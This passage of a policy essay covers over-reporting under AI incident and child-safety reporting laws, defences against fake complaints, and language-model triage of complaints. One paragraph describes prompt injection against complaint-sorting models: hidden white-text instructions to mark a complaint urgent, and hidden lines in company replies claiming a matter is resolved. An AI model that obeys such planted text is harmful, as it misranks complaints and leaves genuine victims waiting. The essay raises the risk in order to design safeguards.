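Laws on AI incidents often require companies to report them. A large fine for failing to report may stop companies from hiding harm, but it can also make the serious cases harder to pick out from the other reports. The economist Előd Takáts showed how this can happen in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), which models how banks report suspected money laundering.

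In the model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, and the government can investigate only some of them. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting less suspicious transactions. If it reports every transaction, the government learns no more about which ones to investigate than if it reported none.

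The same reasoning applies to an AI company that finds signs of danger in its users' conversations. It will report a conversation if

$$p \times F > r$$

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *F* is the fine the company expects for missing a real case and *r* is the cost of a report. A higher *F* lowers the chance at which reporting pays, which is *r*/*F*.

Suppose a report costs $5. The company has 100 conversations that each have an 80% chance of real danger, 1,000 with a 10% chance and 100,000 with a 0.1% chance. The regulator can investigate up to 1,000 reports and can't tell them apart.

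| Expected fine | Company reports if the chance is above | Reports | Real cases among them | Real cases the regulator finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| $500 | 1% | 1,100 | 180 | about 164 |
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 101,100 | 280 | about 3 |

With a moderate fine, the regulator finds twice as many cases as with a tiny one. The heavy fine produces the most complete reporting but the worst result. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. With a $95 fee on top of the $5 cost, a company facing the $10,000 fine would again report only conversations with a chance above 1%.

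The result depends on the company sending reports without a reliable ranking. If it also sent an honest estimate of how serious each conversation was, the regulator could start with the 100 most serious, and the other 101,000 would do little harm. But a company that fears a fine has a reason to mark everything as urgent.

### The model and a million reports from Amazon

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to NCMEC, which passes the reports to police. The 2024 REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and raised the maximum fine for a very large company's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. If Takáts is right, reports should have become more numerous and less useful.

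NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of Amazon's reports contained information that police could act on.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, explains that Amazon was scanning the data it used to train AI models for matches with known abuse images. Amazon deliberately set the scan to accept weak matches, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives. It believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor the digital fingerprint that had matched.

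These reports also created a false pattern. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for several reasons. In the first half of 2025 they ticked it 485,000 times, 380,000 of them in Amazon's reports. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited its article. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. More than 182,000 reports in 2025 did involve offenders who possessed, made or tried to make such images. But for six months the public had a badly wrong idea of the size of the problem, although nobody seems to have intended to mislead them.

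Meta's reports have caused similar trouble. An investigator told a New Mexico court that tips from Meta doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many lacked the necessary images or text or did not describe a crime, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*. Officers suspect that Meta flags too much to avoid penalties. Meta's head of child safety policy also blamed federal law for the over-reporting, according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). Meta has an obvious interest in blaming the law. An NCMEC executive testified that about two-thirds of the specialist police units had at one time declined Meta's tips because they were so poor (reported by MLex).

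All this fits the crying wolf model, but it isn't a clean test, because the REPORT Act widened the duty to report and raised the fines together. Reports would have increased even without the higher fines. Fines also don't explain why Amazon's reports contained so little information. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, but The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes that Amazon did not explain why it lacked the information.

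A simpler explanation may be that the law punishes companies for failing to report but lets them decide how much detail to include, so an empty report protects them as well as a useful one. Events in 2026 support this. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence took place, and said that three of them, including Amazon's AI division and xAI, had improved significantly in the early months of the year. They improved after Bloomberg had exposed the problem, without the lower fines that Takáts recommends. A law on AI incidents should therefore require each report to include certain details, such as the model version, the date and the relevant part of the conversation, before it sets a very large fine.

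### Defences and the honest people they hurt

If reporters must verify their identity with a confirmed phone number, a competitor can't easily invent 35 victims, and a stray AI agent will usually fail to file a report. But a witness to a murder or an employee of an AI company may have good reason to stay anonymous. The SEC lets whistleblowers stay anonymous and still claim an award if they act through a lawyer, who checks who they are. A support group or charity could make the same check for people who are ashamed of a breakdown.

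An agency can count all reports from one source as a single report. The 35 fake reports about B would then count as one if staff could trace them to the same competitor, and B's ratio would fall to about 1.2. But this rule can also hide real victims. If 30 of the 40 delusion reports about A had come through one support group, A's ratio would drop from 6 to 1.7. Harmed people often find each other before they complain, as the Post Office operators did, so staff who find a shared source should check a few of the reports before deciding whether to merge them.

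Staff could give more weight to senders whose earlier reports proved right. This suits companies, charities and law firms, which send enough reports to have a record. Had NCMEC sampled Amazon's reports early and given them less weight, the false surge would have been much smaller. Most harmed people complain only once and have no record. Honest people who have complained before may have a poor record because the company deleted their evidence. A patient attacker can also build a good record with easy, accurate reports and then exploit it.

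If someone frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. When deciding on a suspension, the platform must consider how many unfounded notices they sent, what share of the total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended. This is fairer than a simple limit on numbers, which would block a woman who reports 200 copies of the same fake nude. But the platform decides which notices are unfounded, so if it wrongly rejects her first 50, she may look like an abuser. She should be able to appeal the suspension to an outside body that would look at the pictures. Suspension also doesn't stop a campaign in which 1,000 accounts each send one false notice.

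Fining people for bad-faith reports costs honest people nothing in theory, but someone who isn't sure what a chatbot did to them may stay silent for fear of being wrong. US copyright law avoids much of this problem by making senders of takedown notices pay only for knowing misrepresentations. Those are hard to prove, and data protection authorities have the same difficulty when they must show abusive intent. A penalty that depends on intent also would not cover the Philadelphia tip. For AI agents, it would make more sense to hold the operator responsible for the cost of false submissions, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, because the operator can block its agents from sending forms and has records of what they sent. A person who asks a chatbot to help write a sincere complaint should not face the same liability.

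### What would show how much gaming matters

An agency could test its defences against fake reports by adding some to a copy of its data and asking analysts who don't know about them to look for patterns. If 35 fake reports are enough to raise an alarm, and analysts don't recognise even 500 as fake, the agency needs better checks before it publishes any alarm. It would also have to test the effect of deleting real reports from the copy, since silencing victims may be the easiest attack. To learn how often companies silence people, it could ask a random sample of former users whether they had agreed to keep quiet, and promise them legal protection for answering.

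The crying wolf model is testable too. Under the REPORT Act, the maximum fine for a first failure to report is lower, at $600,000, for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users. Researchers could compare how report quality changed at companies just above and just below that size, although the difference in fines may be too small to matter. A better experiment would be to require minimum information in reports from some companies a year before others, then count how many reports from each group led police to a child or an offender.

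Independent reviewers should examine a random sample of the removal requests that platforms granted and refused under the Take It Down Act. Suppose they found that 2% of requests were false and that platforms had wrongly refused 20% of the true ones. Stricter checks would then be a mistake, because they would hurt victims far more than the false requests do. If 40% were false, the case for an appeal and a penalty would be very strong. Reviewers could also check how many of the rejected notices from people suspended under Article 23 were right.

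## Can intake forms and language models do the sorting?

People can now write complaints much faster than officials can read them. Fees, identity checks and similar filters narrow that gap by slowing submissions, but a complaint body could also read faster. If its capacity kept up with submissions, it would have little reason to turn anyone away, and much of the dispute over these filters would disappear.

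Public bodies have started on this cautiously. They introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 flooding cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, for example to gauge opinion across many public comments or to detect fake medical certificates. Nearly all of these tools handle a single step. In 13 cases the body redesigned its service, but only in small ways. One example is a South Korean service for checking that a court case number is genuine.

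*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) reports how much time such a tool saves. A Russian-language government agency had to label each letter from the public as a complaint, an application or a proposal and send it to the right department. On 1,500 test letters, individual staff chose the correct label 67% of the time, while two language-processing models were correct 78% and 82% of the time. The agency adopted the less accurate model because it took fewer resources to retrain, and staff confirmed or corrected every label. Average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25.

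The same staff could therefore sort about twice as many letters, but complaints to the CFPB doubled in one year. The model needed less than two seconds per letter, and human checking took nearly all the remaining time. When 100 letters arrived at once for five reviewers, the average time rose to 18.6 minutes. Sorting can keep up with a surge in complaints only if people stop checking every result, and investigating them would still take as long as before. Beskorovainyi led the development of the product and does not report how many letters the timings cover, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere.

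### Asking for less text and more facts

A form with one large box encourages people to write long essays. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase* reports that a tenant in New Zealand used AI to claim $40,000 over problems including unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, and that the tribunal awarded $80.

Kingsley Napley's *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026), by a lawyer who investigates cases for professional regulators, suggests a word limit on the first statement only. Staff would then ask for evidence if the case needed it. This avoids the main drawback of a page limit on the whole case, which is that it can stop people from submitting relevant documents.

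Separate fields for the main facts would help even more. This is how they might have worked for the Utah mother:

| Field | What she could have given | What staff could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT, on her son's account | Contact the right company and compare similar reports |
| Date | Roughly when she saw the advice | Identify the model version and narrow the search |
| Quoted output | Any words she remembered or had copied | Find the passage in the records |
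| Harm | Advice to stop prescribed medication during a breakdown | Separate her complaint from billing disputes |
| Urgency | It was still happening | Alert a person the same day |
| Permission to retrieve logs | Only her son could give it, but she could ask for preservation | Stop the company deleting the evidence |

The urgency field probably matters most for her, and the date and permission fields matter most for anyone who later has to check what happened. Most people think their own complaint is urgent, so the form should judge urgency by asking about facts, such as whether someone has stopped taking medication. If the answer is yes, the form could also show a crisis line number before any official reads the complaint.

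Every field except contact details should allow "I don't know". If the form had required an exact quotation, the mother might have given up or asked a chatbot to supply one. The form also needs a short free-text box for harms that nobody has listed yet.

### Asking whether AI helped

Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, rules on matters such as unfair dismissal. It received 44,039 cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost matching the record set over the whole of the previous year. Its president says weak cases have become harder to identify and dispose of quickly, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

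The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) announced that from 20 October people must say when and how they used generative AI and check that their documents are correct. Witness statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words. The commission's *Exposure draft* (2026) shows how this might look on a form. Applicants tick "yes" or "no" to say whether they used AI. Those who tick "yes" then tick four more boxes to confirm that the facts and evidence exist, the laws and cases exist and support the argument, the quotations are accurate, and everything else is correct and relevant. If they haven't checked, the commission might dismiss the case or order them to pay costs.

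Asking people whether they used AI does little to help sort complaints. In a survey of 408 applicants, about 40% had used AI, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*. Some checked its answers and asked it to argue against their own case, while others accepted whatever it wrote and tended to bring weaker claims. A "yes" doesn't distinguish the two groups. The survey research also found that people disclose AI use more readily when they think it won't count against them, so a body that moved disclosed complaints down the queue would soon get fewer honest answers.

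The four boxes could do more good, because they tell people what to check while they can still correct it. The rules are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether they reduce errors. A form for AI harm should also ask where each quotation came from, so that staff can set aside "admissions" that the user later got the chatbot to make.

### AI-written complaints do better

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran detection software on 1.13 million complaints to the CFPB and found that the share very probably written by AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used a different measure and estimated that AI had helped with about 18% of the text in such complaints by late 2024. A small sample from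 the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service suggested that AI had contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. The service also reports that heavy AI use in some types of case has made people less willing to compromise and pushed more cases to the final stage.

Companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it. People who used AI may have differed in other ways, so Shin and colleagues compared areas where AI use was more or less likely because of internet access and the share of people speaking another language at home. They estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The method assumes that these local differences affected relief only through AI use. The differences didn't predict relief before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

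Experiments with 1,010 people had similar results. Participants read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited for style without changing the facts, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points. When the edited and original versions were equally long, the gain was 0.17, so some of the 0.3-point gain may have come from length.

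Shin and colleagues report that these gains went disproportionately to people who would otherwise have done worse, and they suggest building AI writing help into complaint forms so that everyone has it. It would be better to have the same software ask for a missing date or quotation, which helps the investigator as well as the complainant. The results show that human readers already reward polish, so a model that does the same would not introduce a new unfairness.

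### From inbox to investigator

An automated system could begin by grouping duplicates. It would convert each complaint into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flag complaints with similar numbers as possible duplicates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes this for public comments on US regulations, with officials answering each group's objections together and disclosing how much weight they give to different kinds of comment. Complaints with similar meanings may describe different incidents, so the software should also compare products, dates and accounts.

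A language model would then extract the claims. From the Utah complaint, it should list the advice about medication, the statements about the parents, the worsening delusions and the request to make it stop, and link each to the sentence it came from. It has to be able to apply several labels to one complaint. When Beskorovainyi examined 100 letters that a model had misclassified, 42 contained two different requests, such as a report of a broken lift and a request to repair it.

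The next task is finding emergencies, where mistakes are most dangerous. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models sorted emergency department patients much better than older software but tended to underuse the highest urgency rating. A complaint body would need to correct for this by setting a low threshold for alerting a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reported more encouraging results for a chatbot that questions customers and directs them to help. More than 90% of the customers it handed over needed the handover, and it handed over more than 90% of those who needed it. At a rate of 90%, it would still miss 20 of every 200 people who needed a handover.

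Checking citations is easier, because software can look up each law or past decision in an official database and mark those it can't find. Australia's tribunal makes this simpler by requiring professional representatives to link to every case they cite, as Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* explains. A lookup can't show whether a real case is relevant. An invented case also doesn't make the complaint false, since someone whose bank really did take their money may have trusted a chatbot to find the law.

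The system then ranks the complaints, and its ranking depends heavily on the data it was trained on. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, trained a model on about 177,000 complaints about bank accounts to predict which would end in a payment. Given one complaint that ended in a payment and one that didn't, the model would rank the paid one higher about 78% of the time. But one of its strongest predictors was the name of the bank. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One generally paid in under 15%. A regulator that used this ranking to choose cases would give the lowest priority to customers of the banks that pay least often, although some of those banks may be the ones it most needs to investigate.

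Finally, the system sends each complaint to a person or an automatic reply. In the simulated conversations in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), AI agents did best on problems with an obvious solution, such as a disputed charge or a wrong delivery, and worse on problems that remained unresolved. Many complaints to the FTC about AI companies concern subscriptions, so a company could let software handle those refunds and give its staff more time for people like the Utah mother.

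### The same complaint in 36 styles

The most thorough test of language models on real complaints measured whether wording changes the result. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite CFPB complaints in the styles of 36 kinds of people, who differed in age, education, social status and where they lived. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a correction or money. The main results come from 1,000 complaints Priest had set aside for a final test.

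Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point. Inconsistency was the larger problem. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

That figure is low partly because the systems awarded money in only about 9% to 11% of cases. Priest's figures imply that when one version of a complaint won money, another version would have won nothing 11% to 28% of the time. Some of the rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded those that two other AI models had flagged. Nobody seems to have tested human staff on the same 36 versions, so the staff may be no more consistent.

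Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed about 90% of one system's gaps by education and status, but it reversed two of another system's gaps and made neither system clearly more consistent. It also made complaints sound less emotional, which could hide a person's distress, so staff should always be able to see the original.

The gaps between groups may not be as small for other complainants. Priest didn't test dialect, race or people writing in a second language, and used AI imitations of how groups write. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant bias in a decision task. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on incident descriptions that varied the race, gender or religious appearance of the people involved. Bias appeared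 when the seriousness of the incident was unclear and largely disappeared when the priority was obvious. The seriousness of complaints about chatbot delusions is often unclear too, which is another reason to ask for specific facts on the form.

Priest had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, and so could not measure their accuracy. *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (2026) labeled each CFPB complaint with the category the consumer had chosen. Its baseline models reached an average precision of only 0.606 at detecting identity theft, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models may do better, and some of the apparent errors may come from consumers choosing the wrong category.

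### When nobody reads the complaint

The law may forbid a body from letting these systems close complaints on their own. Schmitz and colleagues note that many countries restrict automated decisions by government, and recommend that governments establish what is legal before a surge arrives. European data protection authorities must examine each complaint diligently, and a court would probably not accept a model's score as a diligent examination.

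People can also write text to steer the model. A complainant could hide an instruction in white text telling the model to mark the complaint as urgent. A company could hide a line in its reply saying that it has resolved the matter. Software can remove hidden text, but a false claim in the visible text may work better. When Priest added a documented bank error and a financial loss to complaints, the responses from all three systems became much more generous. Such facts should affect the outcome, but the systems could not verify them.

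A regulator would create a conflict of interest by using one of OpenAI's models to sort complaints about ChatGPT, even if nobody at OpenAI interfered. A model trained to treat certain answers as acceptable might classify complaints about them as unfounded. The regulator could test for this by changing only the company's name in a set of complaints, or by having a competitor's model sort the same set. The conflict is harder to avoid inside an AI company, and Priest warns that firms could tune such systems in their own favour while still passing tests for group bias. An outside reviewer would need to read a random sample of the complaints that the company's system had closed.

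These dangers are much smaller if the model may move a complaint up the queue but can't close it or move it down. A manipulated or mistaken result then makes staff check a complaint unnecessarily, although thousands of complaints wrongly marked urgent could still hide the truly urgent ones. The benefit could be large, since complaints can wait for months at a regulator such as the ICO and a model can read a new one within seconds. The Financial Ombudsman Service has people make its own decisions, and it wants financial firms to show that their automated sorting actively finds vulnerable customers.

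### What a convincing test would measure

Existing tests are a poor basis for giving AI agents a larger role in handling complaints. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents. They looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks making up a whole process, and that report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all of their criteria.

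A complaint body could run its own test by letting a model sort real complaints for several months without showing staff the results. Investigators who didn't know the model's ratings would then examine a random sample, including complaints it would have closed, and check them against conversation logs where possible. A fair test would compare the model with the existing staff and their queue. In Beskorovainyi's agency, staff mislabeled a third of letters.

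A complaint body would need to know more than a model's overall accuracy. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) recommends reporting how often a model declines to classify a case when it should and how often it is confidently wrong. For a complaint body, the most important number is the share of emergencies the model misses. To show that the model misses fewer than about 1%, the body would need to test it on about 300 real emergencies and find no misses. If one complaint in 200 is an emergency, investigators would have to read about 60,000 complaints to find that many, so several regulators would probably have to pool their cases. Rewriting ten emergencies in 30 styles would not be a substitute, because the model would still be tested on only ten different emergencies.
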